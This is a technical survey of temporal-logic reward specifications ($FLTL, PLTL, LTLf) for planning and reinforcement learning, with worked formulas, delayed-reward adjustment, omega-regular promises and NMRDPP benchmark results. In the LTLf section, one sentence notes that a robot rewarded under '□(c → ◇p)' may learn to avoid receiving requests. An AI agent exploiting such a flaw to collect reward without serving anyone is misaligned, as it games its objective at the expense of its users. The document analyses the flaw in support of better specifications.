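4. **List some short histories and mark the ones that should bring reward.** With a single proposition there are only 14 histories of up to three states, so this takes a few minutes. It is a good way to find sound formulas with the wrong meaning. For example, the 2006 pattern for rewarding p at most once every k steps rewards none of the 14 when k = 2, so its neglect of the first p would show up at once. Mistakes that need a longer history, such as a deadline that is one step too generous after ten steps, will escape.

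5. **Leave the exception for ⊥ switched on during planning.** It costs almost nothing and may catch a formula that somebody changed after the other checks. But it misses faults in states that the planner never reaches, and choices that progression makes silently, as with □(p → $) ∨ □(¬p → $).

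## What can be done when a reward really depends on the future?

Someone who writes ○p → $ with the number 10 wants the agent to receive 10 now if p is true at the next stage, which the history so far cannot show. The simplest repair is to wait one stage and then pay:

○(p → $)

This formula is in constructor form, so it is reward-normal and progression handles it correctly.

### Adjusting the amount

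A later reward counts for less, so the number attached to the formula has to rise. If a reward r belongs to stage i but arrives k stages later, the right amount is r/β^k, because

β^(i+k) · r/β^k = β^i · r

With r = 10, β = 0.9 and k = 1, the agent should receive 11.11. In the two-state process, action b in s0 makes p true at the next stage with probability 0.5, so the delayed reward is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 11.11 = 5, the same as a reward of 10 now with probability 0.5.

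The same adjustment works for repeated rewards. The formula □(○p → $) was meant to reward the coffee robot one stage before each delivery, and its repaired form □○(p → $) rewards each delivery when it happens. In the eight-stage example, rewards of 10 at stages 0, 3, 4 and 6 have the same total discounted value, 29.17, as rewards of 11.11 at the deliveries, which occur at stages 1, 4, 5 and 7. The formula $ U ○p, which should reward every stage until p is about to become true, is repaired as ○($ U p), again with 11.11 in place of 10.

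Control theorists use the same principle for costs. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) shows that a process may collect a cost at a different stage from the one that causes it, provided that the discounting is right. The results cover both constant and random delays, and reduce a process with delays to one without them that differs only in the size of its state space. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) uses the factor 1/β^k to build test tasks for learning programs. The delay leaves the best policies unchanged but makes them harder to learn, because the program has to ignore more irrelevant information between an action and its reward. If a task ends before the k stages are over, the outstanding rewards all arrive at the last step, each adjusted for its shorter wait. This works only because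 the size of those rewards is already known, whereas a reward that depends on p at the next stage has no correct value if there is no next stage.

Another advantage of delaying the reward when k is greater than 1 is that the agent has a reason to keep working towards p. If it already had its reward of 10, it would gain nothing by doing so in the remaining stages.

Sometimes the wait varies but has a limit. Suppose the robot should earn 10 at the moment of a request if it delivers within the next three stages. One solution is to pay at the deadline in every case:

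□((c ∧ ◇₃p) → ○○○$) : 13.72

One option is to give a reward of 10/0.9³. Another is to give the reward at the first delivery, using a separate formula for each possible wait, with rewards of 11.11, 12.35 and 13.72.

### Waits without a limit

Suppose the agent should receive a reward of 10 at stage 0 if p ever becomes true. If p first becomes true at stage k, the correct delayed reward is 10/0.9^k, which is 28.68 for k = 10 and about 1,940 for k = 50. No finite specification can give the correct reward for every k, because each formula has one fixed number and a finite list of numbers can add up to only finitely many different rewards. There would also be infinitely many expanded states, because each would have to record how long the agent has waited.

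Fixed reward amounts distort the goal. In the two-state process, p eventually becomes true with probability 1 whether the agent always chooses a or always chooses b, so both policies should be worth 10. A fixed reward of 10 at the first p makes them worth 4.74 and 8.18. Twenty formulas with the correct amounts for waits of 1 to 20 stages raise these values to 8.78 and almost exactly 10, but still undervalue the slower policy.

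Changing the discounting instead of the reward avoids the problem. *DeepLTL* (2024) describes "eventual discounting", a technique by Voloshin and colleagues that applies the discount factor once per visit to a desired state instead of once per stage. A single reward therefore has the same weight however late it comes. The paper illustrates the need for this with a choice between two actions. One always leads to a cycle that contains a desired state, and the other does so with probability 0.99 but otherwise leads to a dead end. Ordinary discounting can favour the risky action. For instance, if the risky action's cycle reaches a desired state at every stage and the safe one's only at every second stage, then with β = 0.9 the risky action is worth 9.9 and the safe one 5.26. Eventual discounting suits an agent whose only aim is to meet such a condition. An agent that also earns ordinary rewards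 would need two kinds of discounting at once.

A condition such as "p never happens" is harder because no finite history confirms it. p may always still happen later, so there is no stage at which to give the reward. $FLTL cannot state the rule "reward now if p never happens", because the rule's official form would need "eventually", which $FLTL lacks.

One possible substitute is to give the reward in instalments. The formula $ U p with the number 1 rewards every stage until p becomes true. With β = 0.9, the instalments add up to 10 if p never happens, but if p first happens at stage 10, the agent has already collected 6.51 instead of nothing. Raising β to 0.99 and cutting the instalment to 0.1 reduces the 6.51 to 0.96, although changing β also changes the weight of every other reward. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) shows that, under stated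 assumptions, small repeated rewards can stand in for a condition that requires certain states to keep recurring if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

Instalments are also less sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. Suppose p has a chance of 1 in 1,000 of happening at each stage after the first. Sooner or later it will happen, so a true reward for "never" is worth 0, whereas it would be worth 10 if the chance were zero. The instalments are worth 9.91 in the first case and 10 in the second. Alur et al. study a discounted temporal logic for processes with unknown transition probabilities. They value this insensitivity to the distant future because it allows a program to learn with guarantees from limited experience.

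### Leaving the reward open on purpose

Thiébaux and colleagues also suggested that $FLTL formulas that do not settle the reward could describe decision processes with uncertainty about which reward arrives ("the dessert or the movie") and when ("some time next week, before it rains"). They left this for future work, along with extensions such as "eventually" and unrestricted negation, and warned that handling these by progression without backtracking would be "another matter".

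The dessert or the movie is easier to handle if the choice is random. Suppose dessert is worth 4, the movie is worth 10, and each is equally likely. An agent that maximises expected reward can plan as if the prize were a certain 7, so the ordinary pair (f : 7) is enough. The uncertainty matters more to a program that has to learn the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends reward machines, which are automata that output a reward at each step, to noisy rewards. Ordinary reward machines cannot represent these because they output a definite number. The probabilistic reward machines in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) similarly return a probability distribution over rewards. In these machines the distribution depends only on what has happened so far, so the reward does not depend on the future.

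If somebody other than the agent chooses the prize, a planner needs to know how that person chooses, and a formula such as $ ∨ ○$ doesn't contain that information. The formula also has only one reward constant, $, with one value, so it cannot distinguish a dessert prize from a movie prize. Gretton later introduced several numbered reward constants, but used them to describe more sets of histories, not to model uncertainty.

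"Before it rains" brings back the original difficulty. Let w mean "it is raining", and consider a promise to pay today, or tomorrow if tomorrow is dry:

$ ∨ ○(¬w ∧ $)

Without a forecast, the only way to be sure of keeping this promise is to give the reward today. B_f does this, since it contains all one-state histories. Progression instead postpones the reward. The agent receives it tomorrow if tomorrow is dry, but if it rains, the formula becomes ⊥ and the planner stops with an exception.

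### Rewards in exchange for promises

A different approach is to give the agent the reward now and restrict what it may do afterwards. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to extend regular decision processes, in which the available transitions and rewards can depend on a condition on the past that a finite automaton can check. It adds conditions on the infinite future, called lookaheads or promises.

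At each step, the agent chooses an action and a promise about the sequence of states that starts with the next one. The promise can affect the reward and the probabilities of the next states. It can be any ω-regular condition, which is a condition on infinite sequences that a suitable finite automaton can recognise. These conditions include everything that ordinary future-tense logic can express, such as "p never happens" and "p happens infinitely often".

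A run is valid if every promise made along it comes true, and a strategy is valid if its runs are valid with probability 1. If a strategy is not valid, its payoff is ⊥, the worst possible outcome in this model, regardless of the rewards collected. This applies even if a promise fails with probability only 0.001.

The model's version of "10 now if p is true next" is therefore quite different from the earlier ones. Suppose that in each state of the two-state process, the agent can get a reward of 10 at stage 0 by promising that p will be true at stage 1. The table compares this reward with the official meaning of ○p → $ and with the delayed reward.

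| First state and action | Chance that p is true next | ○p → $ : 10, official meaning | ○(p → $) : 11.11, expected value | 10 for promising p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, action a | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| s0, action b | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| s1, action c (stay) | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| s1, action d (go back) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets the reward under the official meaning if p is merely possible, under the delayed formula if p occurs, and under the promise only if p is certain. An agent in s0 cannot make the promise because neither action guarantees p. Promises therefore suit conditions that the agent can control and are a poor way to reward lucky outcomes.

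They can, however, reward conditions that no finite history can confirm. In s1, the agent could accept a reward of 10 immediately for promising that p will be true for ever, and would then have to choose c at every later stage. The planner enforces the promise by considering only strategies that are certain to keep it. In $FLTL, by contrast, the agent does not choose whether to accept a condition, and a reward never restricts its later actions.

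Hahn and colleagues illustrate the combination of rewards and promises with a robot that serves a clean laboratory and a dirty one. It earns a reward whenever it reaches the dirty laboratory from the clean one. Passing through the dirty area commits it to visiting a decontamination station, which charges a fee, before it enters the clean laboratory again. It must also promise to visit both laboratories infinitely often. One door offers a shorter route but has a "zapper" that may permanently disable the robot. The promise makes the robot take the longer, safe route, whereas without it the robot would use the shorter one if the risk were small enough.

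Promises can also leave a problem without a best strategy. In another of Hahn and colleagues' examples, the agent chooses a or b at every step, earns 1 for a and 0 for b, and has to promise infinitely many b's. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing a fifty times and then b forever is worth about 9.95. The agent can always earn slightly more by postponing the b's, but no valid strategy reaches 10. The method therefore looks for strategies whose value comes within any chosen margin of the upper limit.

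### The cost of planning with promises

To find such strategies, Hahn and colleagues first build an automaton that checks all the promises together. It needs only one more mode than the automaton that describes the individual promises, however many promises the agent makes. They then convert it into another kind of automaton, which may be exponentially larger and sometimes allows a choice of next state. They prove that these choices can be made without knowing the future, so a planner can combine the automaton with the decision process. The planner's first priority is to ensure that the agent keeps its promises with probability 1, and its second is to maximise discounted reward.

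The worst-case computing time is polynomial in the size of the decision process and exponential in the size of the automaton that describes the promises. If the promises are temporal logic formulas, it is doubly exponential in their length. These bounds are tight because even a single promise at the start, with a reward of 1 for making it, requires the planner to decide whether the agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1, and that problem is already this hard.

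Typical promises take much less computation. Hahn and colleagues tested their construction on 10,000 random formulas with four propositions each, and it finished within ten minutes on 99.47% of them. The automata had about 48,000 modes on average and at most 25 million, which simplification reduced to an average of 7 and a maximum of 320. Computing a strategy for the laboratory robot took 20 minutes on a laptop processor. The experiments provide little evidence about larger decision processes, since that robot was the only complete planning problem.

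Promises that a finite sequence of states can break, such as "p never happens", are a simpler special case. The planner only has to track the open promises and discard any combination in which one has failed. The $FLTL planner's control formulas work in much the same way, except that they apply from the start and earn no reward.

Other recent work on infinite-future conditions also combines automata with rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates such a condition into a long-run average reward and proves that the translation preserves the best policies. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) ranks two objectives, as Hahn and colleagues do, first maximising the chance of meeting a condition and then a separate average reward. In both papers, a single condition covers the whole run, whereas an omega-regular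 decision process can attach a different promise and reward to each action. *The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "lookahead" in another sense, for agents that see the actual rewards of the next few steps before they act. These agents' rewards do not depend on keeping a promise.

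## Is it better to state rewards in the past tense or the future tense?

Past-tense formulas are safer to write, because they cannot make a reward depend on the future. Future-tense formulas with $ let a planner construct expanded states while it searches, and in tests from 2003 and 2006 this made planning faster for some kinds of reward and slower for others. Much recent work instead evaluates an ordinary future-tense formula on each finite history, which needs no reward constant.

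### The same rewards in both tenses

The table follows the patterns in the 2006 paper by Thiébaux and colleagues. In the past-tense column, ⊖≤k c means that c was true in at least one of the k stages before the present one, and ⊖ᵏ means ⊖ applied k times. In the last row, an elevator passenger wants to arrive one stage after boarding, where b means "the passenger is aboard" and v means "the passenger has arrived", which stays true afterwards.

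| Reward | Past tense (PLTL) | Future tense ($FLTL) | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| every p | p | □(p → $) | nowhere |
| the first p | p ∧ ¬⊖(⊤ S p) | ¬p U (p ∧ $) | nowhere |
| the first p after each command c | p ∧ ⊖(¬p S c) | □(c → ○(¬p U (p ∧ $))) | nowhere |
| every p after the first command | p ∧ (⊤ S c) | □(c → ○□(p → $)) | p at the stage of the first command |
| p within k steps of a command | p ∧ ⊖≤k c | □(c → □ₖ(p → $)) | nowhere |
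| p ever since q | p S q | □(q → ($ U ¬p)) | q at a stage where p is false |
| p at most once every k steps | p ∧ ⊖¬p ∧ … ∧ ⊖ᵏ¬p | □((○ᵏ⁺¹p ∧ □ₖ¬p) → ○ᵏ⁺¹$) | first p at stage k |
| non-stop arrival | v ∧ ⊖⊖(¬b ∧ ¬v) | □((¬b ∧ ¬v ∧ ○○v) → ○○$) | nowhere |

The three mismatches all occur at the edges of a pattern. Suppose the first command for coffee and a delivery both come at stage 4. The past-tense formula for "every p after the first command" rewards that delivery, but the future-tense one does not, because its ○ delays the start until stage 5. Without the ○, the two formulas agree.

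"p ever since q" can be written as p S q in the past tense or □(q → ($ U ¬p)) in the future tense, but the two formulas can give different rewards. Suppose q is true only at stage 2 and p only at stages 3 and 4. The past-tense formula gives a reward at stages 2, 3 and 4, since "since" does not require p at the stage where q is true. The future-tense formula gives none, because p is false at stage 2 and $ U ¬p is therefore already satisfied there. To match p S q, the future-tense formula has to be □(q → ($ ∧ ○($ U ¬p))). Alternatively, the past-tense formula can be changed to p S (p ∧ q), which matches the original future-tense formula.

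The formulas for "at most once every k steps" go wrong in both tenses. With k = 1, the past-tense formula rewards the history in which p is first false and then true, but the future-tense formula, which starts counting at stage 0, does not. The past-tense formula ignores a p at stage 0 because it contains ⊖¬p, which is false when there is no previous stage. Writing ¬⊖≤k p instead fixes this, since p cannot have held before the start. The corrected past-tense formula agrees with the repaired future-tense formula, which adds "∧ (¬p U (p ∧ $))".

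Even the repaired versions count from the last p rather than the last reward, so if k = 2 and p is true at every second stage, only the first p is ever rewarded. Counting from the last reward would require rewarding every other stage when k = 1 and p is always true, and PLTL cannot express that kind of counting.

The non-stop passenger comes from an elevator problem that Thiébaux and colleagues adapted from the Miconic planning benchmark. Their paper gives past-tense and future-tense formulas for two other kinds of passenger, and the two versions differ in both cases. One pair rewards the elevator if a passenger who needs supervision has a supervisor aboard for the whole ride, but the future-tense version also gives the reward for passengers who need no supervision.

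The other reward is for passengers who want to travel in one direction only. The past-tense formula checks every move since boarding. The future-tense formula, even with an indexing error corrected, starts a new check at every stage the passenger is aboard, including the last one before arrival. If a passenger boards at floor 3, rides down to floor 1 and then up to floor 5, the check that starts at floor 1 covers only the upward move, so the elevator gets its reward. Every passenger's last move is either up or down, so with the matching formula for downward travel, the elevator earns this reward for every passenger who wants direct travel, whatever the route. The check should start only when the passenger boards.

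### Which tense keeps rewards out of the future?

A PLTL formula refers only to the history so far, so PLTL has no counterpart of ○p → $. Every PLTL formula describes exactly one set of histories, so nobody has to check reward-normality and no planner has to stop with an exception. In $FLTL, the modeller has to avoid formulas that are not reward-normal, and can do so by using constructor formulas, though this requires some awkward paraphrases.

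That is a strong argument for the past tense, but it applies to only one kind of mistake. The formula p ∧ ⊖¬p is well defined, but it is false at stage 0 even if p holds there.

Which tense feels more natural depends on the reward. Thiébaux and colleagues contrast giving children a strawberry dessert because they have been good all day with promising them a movie if they tidy their room. Let g mean "the children are behaving" and t mean "it is dessert time". In the past tense, the dessert rule is t ∧ ¬(⊤ S ¬g), "it is dessert time and there has been no misbehaviour". The future-tense version, (t → $) U ¬g, is shorter but takes more thought to understand. For the movie, let m mean "the parent makes the promise" and r mean "the room is tidy". The future-tense formula □(m → ○(¬r U (r ∧ $))) describes events in the order they happen, while the past-tense formula r ∧ ⊖(¬r S m) starts from the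 tidy room and works back to the promise.

Long sequences are also easier to read in the future tense. A reward for heads, heads, tails is □(h → ○(h → ○(¬h → $))) in $FLTL. In PLTL it is ¬h ∧ ⊖h ∧ ⊖⊖h, which lists the tosses backwards. This hardly matters with three tosses, but with twelve events it is easy to miscount the ⊖ operators.

### What the planner has to remember

The original reason for using the future tense was computational. Gretton, Price and Thiébaux explain in *NMRDPP* that each approach chose the logic that suited its solver.

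Planners handle past-tense formulas by regression, the backward counterpart of progression. Regression takes a formula and the current state and returns what must have been true of the history up to the previous stage for the formula to hold now. For example, if p is true and q is false in the current state, regressing ⊖¬q ∧ (p S q) gives ¬q ∧ (p S q). This means that at the previous stage q must have been false, and p must have been true ever since q was last true.

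Researchers have used regression in three ways:

- The simple past-tense method labels each expanded state with every part of the reward formulas that is true of the history so far. A planner can do this during its search, but the labels record many differences that will never affect a reward.
- The minimising past-tense method first goes through all states of the original process and works out which parts of the formulas can still matter in each. Only then does it construct the expanded states.
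- The structured past-tense method adds variables for the parts of the formulas and never lists the states. Its solver works with decision diagrams, which are graphs that represent large tables compactly, and it can ignore variables that turn out to be irrelevant. A variant first works out which combinations of variables are reachable from the start.

The future-tense method needs no preparation, because progression produces each label as the planner reaches the state. But it cannot look ahead, so it sometimes stores information about the past that will never affect the rewards. Thiébaux and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *blind minimality*. An expanded process is blind-minimal if every expanded state is reachable and no two versions of the same original state lead to the same rewards on all continuations, including those that the available actions could never produce. True minimality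 considers only the possible continuations, so it may allow more versions to merge.

One example has two propositions, p and q, which both start out false. The agent earns a reward whenever q is true and p was true two stages earlier. While p is false, action a makes each proposition true with probability 0.8, independently. So with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, it makes p true and leaves q false. After that no action has any effect, and the agent can never earn a reward. The truly minimal process needs only one state for this dead end, but the future-tense method creates two. On arrival, it has to check whether q will be true two stages later. One stage later, it has to check q at each of the next two stages. The method creates a separate state for each case because progression cannot detect that q will never be true.

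In practice the program only approximates blind minimality, because its fast simplification misses some formulas that mean the same thing.

### The experiments of 2003 and 2006

To compare these methods, Gretton and colleagues built NMRDPP, the first reported implementation of any of them. It accepts rewards stated in either tense and can pass the resulting process to several solvers, including LAO* (a forward search) and SPUDD (which uses decision diagrams). The 2006 paper extends the 2003 experiments.

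Apart from randomly generated processes, the tests used four artificial ones, each with n propositions that all start out false:

| Process | What the actions do |
|---|---|
| SPUDD-LINEAR | action i makes proposition i true and all lower-numbered ones false |
| SPUDD-EXPON | action i makes proposition i true only if all lower-numbered ones are true, and makes those false |
| ON/OFF | each proposition has an action that tries to turn it on and one that tries to turn it off |
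| COMPLETE | any state can follow any other |

Hoey and colleagues had designed SPUDD-LINEAR and SPUDD-EXPON as the best and worst cases for their solver SPUDD.

The type of reward affected the ranking of the methods much more than the actions did, and it made little difference how random or structured the actions were. The next table lists the fastest and slowest methods on the four artificial processes, with n from 1 to 12.

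| Reward | Growth of the smallest expanded process | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| first time all n propositions are true | constant factor | structured past, with reachability | minimising past |
| n propositions in a fixed sequence from the start | proportional to n | future | structured past |
| two neighbouring propositions at successive stages | polynomial in n | structured past | future |
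| all n propositions true n stages ago | 2ⁿ | structured past | minimising past |

The structured past-tense method was nearly always the fastest until it ran out of memory. For the reward in the last row, it ran out for n above 12, where the other methods could still finish.

The future tense had its clearest success on the reward for a sequence of events. Progression handles one event at a time, and the formula becomes ⊤ as soon as the agent breaks the sequence, so nothing more has to be remembered. The past-tense methods split the formula into separate facts, such as "the third proposition was true three stages ago", and must then reconstruct the order. They also did badly on other rewards that refer to something exactly k stages ago or within the last k stages.

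"All n propositions were true n stages ago" can be written as one statement about the past or as n separate ones, and the longer version also slowed down every method, including progression.

#### Many equal rewards

For n formulas with the same reward, one for each proposition that was true at the previous stage, the future-tense method produced an expanded process at most three times the size of the original. With the minimising past-tense method, the ratio of expanded to original size grew linearly with n, so the process it produced was not minimal.

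For example, each action in ON/OFF changes at most one proposition, so the previous state had one true proposition fewer than the current state, the same number, or one more. These are the only three possible rewards, so three versions of each state are enough. The past-tense method also records which proposition changed, which gives n + 1 versions of each state for n propositions.

A similar count for SPUDD-LINEAR gives an average of about three versions for the future tense and about n for the past tense. But the count does not work for COMPLETE, where the previous state may have had any number of true propositions from 0 to n. These n + 1 possibilities require different rewards, so no correct method can use only three versions once n is greater than 2. Both papers include COMPLETE among the processes for which the limit holds, which must be a mistake.

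The past-tense method can produce the smaller process if the modeller writes one formula for each possible number of true propositions, but the specification is then exponentially long.

#### Triggers and goals

An agent earns a response reward if a goal p is true exactly k stages after a trigger c. The formula is p ∧ ⊖ᵏc in the past tense and □(c → ○ᵏ(p → $)) in the future tense. Gretton and colleagues tested what happens when either the trigger or the goal can never occur.

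- If the goal is unreachable, past-tense methods do well. The formula p ∧ ⊖ᵏc is false whatever happened k stages ago, so there is no need to remember the trigger. The future-tense method remembers every trigger for k stages and only then finds that the goal has failed to occur.
- If the trigger is unreachable, the future-tense method does well. Its formula never changes, so it never tracks the goal, however complicated the goal is. The minimising past-tense method discovers this only after expensive preparation, and the basic structured method never does.

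The future tense suits a reward for the right response to a fire alarm, because the alarm seldom goes off. The past tense is better if the coffee robot gets constant requests but has no coffee.

The same pattern appeared when the trigger or goal was possible but not worth pursuing. In tests on ON/OFF with six propositions, the agent could earn a competing reward for keeping the goal false, or the trigger false. Once the competing reward was high enough, the best policy gave up the response reward. At that point, the structured past-tense method became abruptly faster if the agent was avoiding the goal, and the future-tense method became abruptly faster if it was avoiding the trigger. The minimising method was slow throughout because it analyses the formulas before evaluating any policy.

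The searches in these experiments used no knowledge about the problem and a very crude estimate of future reward. Thiébaux and colleagues say that better estimates and control formulas would help the future-tense method and the structured method with reachability analysis more than the minimising method.

#### The elevator

The elevator problem was meant to test the methods on something more realistic. At each stage, the planner sends the elevator to a floor, where waiting passengers get in and passengers who want that floor get out. In the simple variant, the planner earns 50 the first time each passenger reaches their floor. In the hard variant, it also earns 2 for a non-stop ride, 5 for proper supervision and 10 for travel in one direction.

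In the simple variant, the structured past-tense method with reachability analysis was fastest on small problems but soon ran out of memory, and the future-tense method was fastest on larger ones. Minimisation did not help, because the minimised process was the same size as the one from the simple past-tense method. Both processes distinguish between histories according to who has just arrived, whereas the future-tense labels contain formulas only for passengers who have not arrived yet. With a simple estimate of future reward (50 for each passenger yet to arrive, discounted by one stage), the search examined far fewer states because it stopped visiting floors where nobody was waiting or wanted to get out.

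In the hard variant, the simple and structured past-tense methods quickly ran out of memory, and the future-tense method was again the fastest. Its expanded process was only slightly smaller than the minimised one, so most of its advantage came from skipping minimisation. This comparison is weaker than it looks because there was only one random problem of each size and, if the planner used the formulas as the paper prints them, the past-tense and future-tense methods were solving problems with different rewards.

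All the methods could solve only very small instances. By comparison, in a planning competition in 2000, a planner for deterministic problems solved a hard elevator problem with 20 passengers and 40 floors in about 1,000 seconds on a much weaker computer.

The results are now old. The artificial tests ran on a 2.6 GHz Pentium 4 with 500 MB of memory, and the elevator tests on a dual Pentium 4 with 1 GB. The structured past-tense method usually led until it ran out of memory, so it might do much better on a modern machine. But NMRDPP did not yet include several newer forward-search algorithms, which could have helped the future-tense method. The findings about triggers, goals and equal rewards should last longer, because they depend on what each method has to keep track of rather than on the computer's speed.

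NMRDPP also took part in the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004. The rewards there depended only on the current state, so the results don't show which tense is better for reward formulas, but they show how useful future-tense control formulas can be in a forward search. On six problems of types announced in advance, the version with control formulas reached the goal in every run, and the version without them could not attempt any of them.

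### Evaluating a future-tense formula on each history

The third option, applying future-tense operators only to the history so far, usually uses linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf). The agent receives the reward at every stage where the formula, evaluated from stage 0, is true of the history. "Next" and "eventually" refer only to stages within the history, so ○p is false at the last stage. "Until" is strong, meaning the awaited event has to occur.

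A formula can refer to the present through the abbreviation *last*, which stands for ¬○⊤ and is true only at the final stage of a history. It does much the same job as $:

| Reward | $FLTL | LTLf |
|---|---|---|
| every p | □(p → $) | ◇(p ∧ last) |
| the first p | ¬p U (p ∧ $) | ¬p U (p ∧ last) |
| the first p after each command c | □(c → ○(¬p U (p ∧ $))) | ◇(c ∧ ○(¬p U (p ∧ last))) |
| p ever since q | □(q → ($ ∧ ○($ U ¬p))) | ◇(q ∧ (last ∨ ○□p)) |

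In every row except "the first p", "always … implies" in $FLTL becomes "eventually … and" in LTLf. A $FLTL formula specifies all the rewards that must be given, while an LTLf formula describes one pattern that ends at the present stage.

LTLf rewards have no problem with reward-normality. A formula is either true or false of each finite history, so it always defines exactly one behaviour. For example, ○p caused early rewards in ○p → $, but as an LTLf reward it is false at stage 0, because the history has no stage 1 yet. If p is true at stage 1, the reward starts then.

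Once ○p is true of a history, it remains true of every longer one, so without *last* the agent is rewarded at every later stage as well. Similarly, with ¬p U p, the agent is rewarded at every stage from the first p onward. To give a single reward, the modeller has to remember to include *last*, just as the $FLTL modeller has to put $ in the right place.

Another problem is that some formulas are true when nothing has happened. The formula □(c → ◇p), "every request is eventually served", is true of every history without requests. With a reward of 1 per stage and a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that nobody ever asks for coffee gets the maximum value, 10. A robot that takes a stage to serve each request gets less, so a robot trained on this reward may learn to avoid being asked.

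Translating between the logics by hand is also error-prone. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, express the patterns from 1996 and 2006 in LDLf, an extension of LTLf with regular expressions. At least three of their versions differ from the $FLTL formulas:

- Their expression for "the first p after a command" requires at least one stage without p in between, so a delivery straight after a request earns nothing.
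- In "at most once every k steps", a single p that comes too early rules out all later rewards. With k = 2 and p at stages 0, 1 and 10, the delivery at stage 10 goes unrewarded.
- Their version of "p held until q" can reward q repeatedly, while the $FLTL formula rewards it only once.

Brafman and colleagues argued in 2017 that the LDLf version of "p held until q" is much easier to understand than the $FLTL one. They may be right, but the two versions differ, which shows that relying on intuition is not enough without checking a few histories.

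#### Using automata to remember the past

To make such rewards Markovian, a program converts each formula into an automaton that is in an "accepting" mode whenever the formula is true of the history so far, and adds the automaton's mode to the state. The same method works for past-tense formulas. Reading the history backwards turns a PLTL formula into an LTLf formula. For example, p ∧ ⊖(¬p S c) becomes p ∧ ○(¬p U c). Brafman and colleagues build the automaton for the reversed formula, then reverse its arrows and swap its initial and final modes.

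This weakens the 2006 argument for $FLTL. Thiébaux and colleagues had not expected any method based on PLTL and regression to keep the expanded process small without a lot of computation beforehand. Building an automaton requires only the formula, not the states of the process, and standard algorithms can then reduce the automaton to the smallest possible size. The 2018 paper also describes how to work out the modes during the search without constructing the whole automaton. However, the 2017 paper has no experiments comparing this approach with the older ones.

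The theorem that the expanded process is minimal also needs a qualification. Its proof keeps the accepting modes of different formulas apart so that each can have its own reward, but this separation is unnecessary when the rewards are equal. With n equal rewards in ON/OFF, separate automata would again need n + 1 versions of a state where three are enough, so progression of $FLTL formulas still has an advantage here.

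Some tasks call for a single reward at the end of a run, not one at every stage where the formula is true. Brafman and colleagues handle these by adding an action *stop*, after which no further actions are possible, and a proposition *done*. They replace each reward formula f with *done* ∧ f, so the agent gets no reward for satisfying a formula at an earlier stage.

#### Current practice

Recent papers on reinforcement learning commonly use finite-trace logics. Olivieri and colleagues, for example, use an automaton's mode as the extra memory. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) uses LTLf to track an agent's progress through a task. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that LTLf suits reinforcement learning because training episodes have finite length. Their specifications, like those in $FLTL, consist of pairs of a formula and a number.

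Adalat and Belardinelli's main concern is a weakness that past-tense and $FLTL rewards share. A formula that is only true or false often gives no reward until the agent has completed the whole task, so a learning program has little to learn from before then. Adalat and Belardinelli replace true and false with degrees between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "eventually" takes the largest value so far, and "always" takes the smallest so far. If the degree of p is 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.4, "eventually p" has the values 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. The agent's reward at each step is this value times the number attached to the formula.

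In experiments, these graded rewards did at least as well as true-or-false ones, and in some environments led to greater task completion and faster learning. The automaton needs extra memory for the running maxima and minima, but its size grows only linearly with the length of the formula. However, a graded reward can change which behaviour is best. Without discounting, ten steps at a value of 0.6 earn more than five steps at 1, so an agent may prefer to partly complete a task early and stay there.

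## Which rewards can each tense describe, and how long do the formulas get?

Every reward in the comparison so far has a formula in both tenses, but some rewards have none in either. Suppose a robot should keep a door closed from the start and earn a reward of 1 at every second stage for as long as it succeeds. Let p mean "the door is closed". The rewarded histories are those with an even number of states and p true in all of them, so they end at stages 1, 3, 5 and so on. A planner only has to remember whether the door has always been closed and, if so, whether the number of states so far is odd or even. Yet no PLTL formula or reward-normal $FLTL formula describes these histories.

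### Rewards that require counting

PLTL describes exactly the star-free languages, which are the sets of finite sequences that regular expressions can define using complement but not repetition. Thiébaux and colleagues take this result from a 1985 paper by Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck.

Gretton uses an equivalent definition. A regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) is *noncounting* if, for some number n, replacing n consecutive copies of any stretch of a sequence with n + 1 copies never changes whether the sequence belongs to the language. The door reward fails this test for every n, because exactly one of n and n + 1 is even.

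Gretton proves directly that PLTL formulas cannot count, working up from small formulas to large ones. The only difficult case is "since". The formula f S g describes a history that reaches a stage where g is true, followed by any number of stages where f is true. If f and g cannot count, neither can f S g, because one more stage of the same kind makes no difference.

PLTL can describe fixed durations. Gretton's example of a counting language is a traffic signal that stays red for a fixed number of stages, then green for a fixed number, then orange, but as described this language is star-free. The change of colour shows where each count begins, so a PLTL formula only has to look back a fixed distance. Rewarding every second complete cycle does require counting, unless something in the state distinguishes one cycle from the next. A modeller could add a proposition that flips with each cycle,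 but reward formulas were meant to replace this kind of hand-built memory.

### Does $FLTL reach every star-free behaviour?

Every behaviour that $FLTL can describe is a star-free language. Gretton cites Slaney's result that these behaviours are first-order definable, meaning that a statement about stages and their order ("there is an earlier stage such that …") can pick out the rewarded histories. Gretton concludes only that the behaviours are regular, but for finite sequences the first-order definable languages are exactly the star-free ones, as Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues note in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2025).

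In 2006, Thiébaux and colleagues left open whether $FLTL can describe all star-free behaviours, and saw "little hope" of a practical translation from one tense to the other even if it can.

Artale, Geatti and colleagues, in *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]* (2026), report that formulas of the form □g, where g is in the past tense, have the same expressive power as future-tense formulas without "eventually". If $ is treated as an ordinary proposition, □(g → $) has this form, so some future-tense formula is equivalent to it. That formula may contain ¬$, however, which $FLTL does not allow, so the result does not settle the question.

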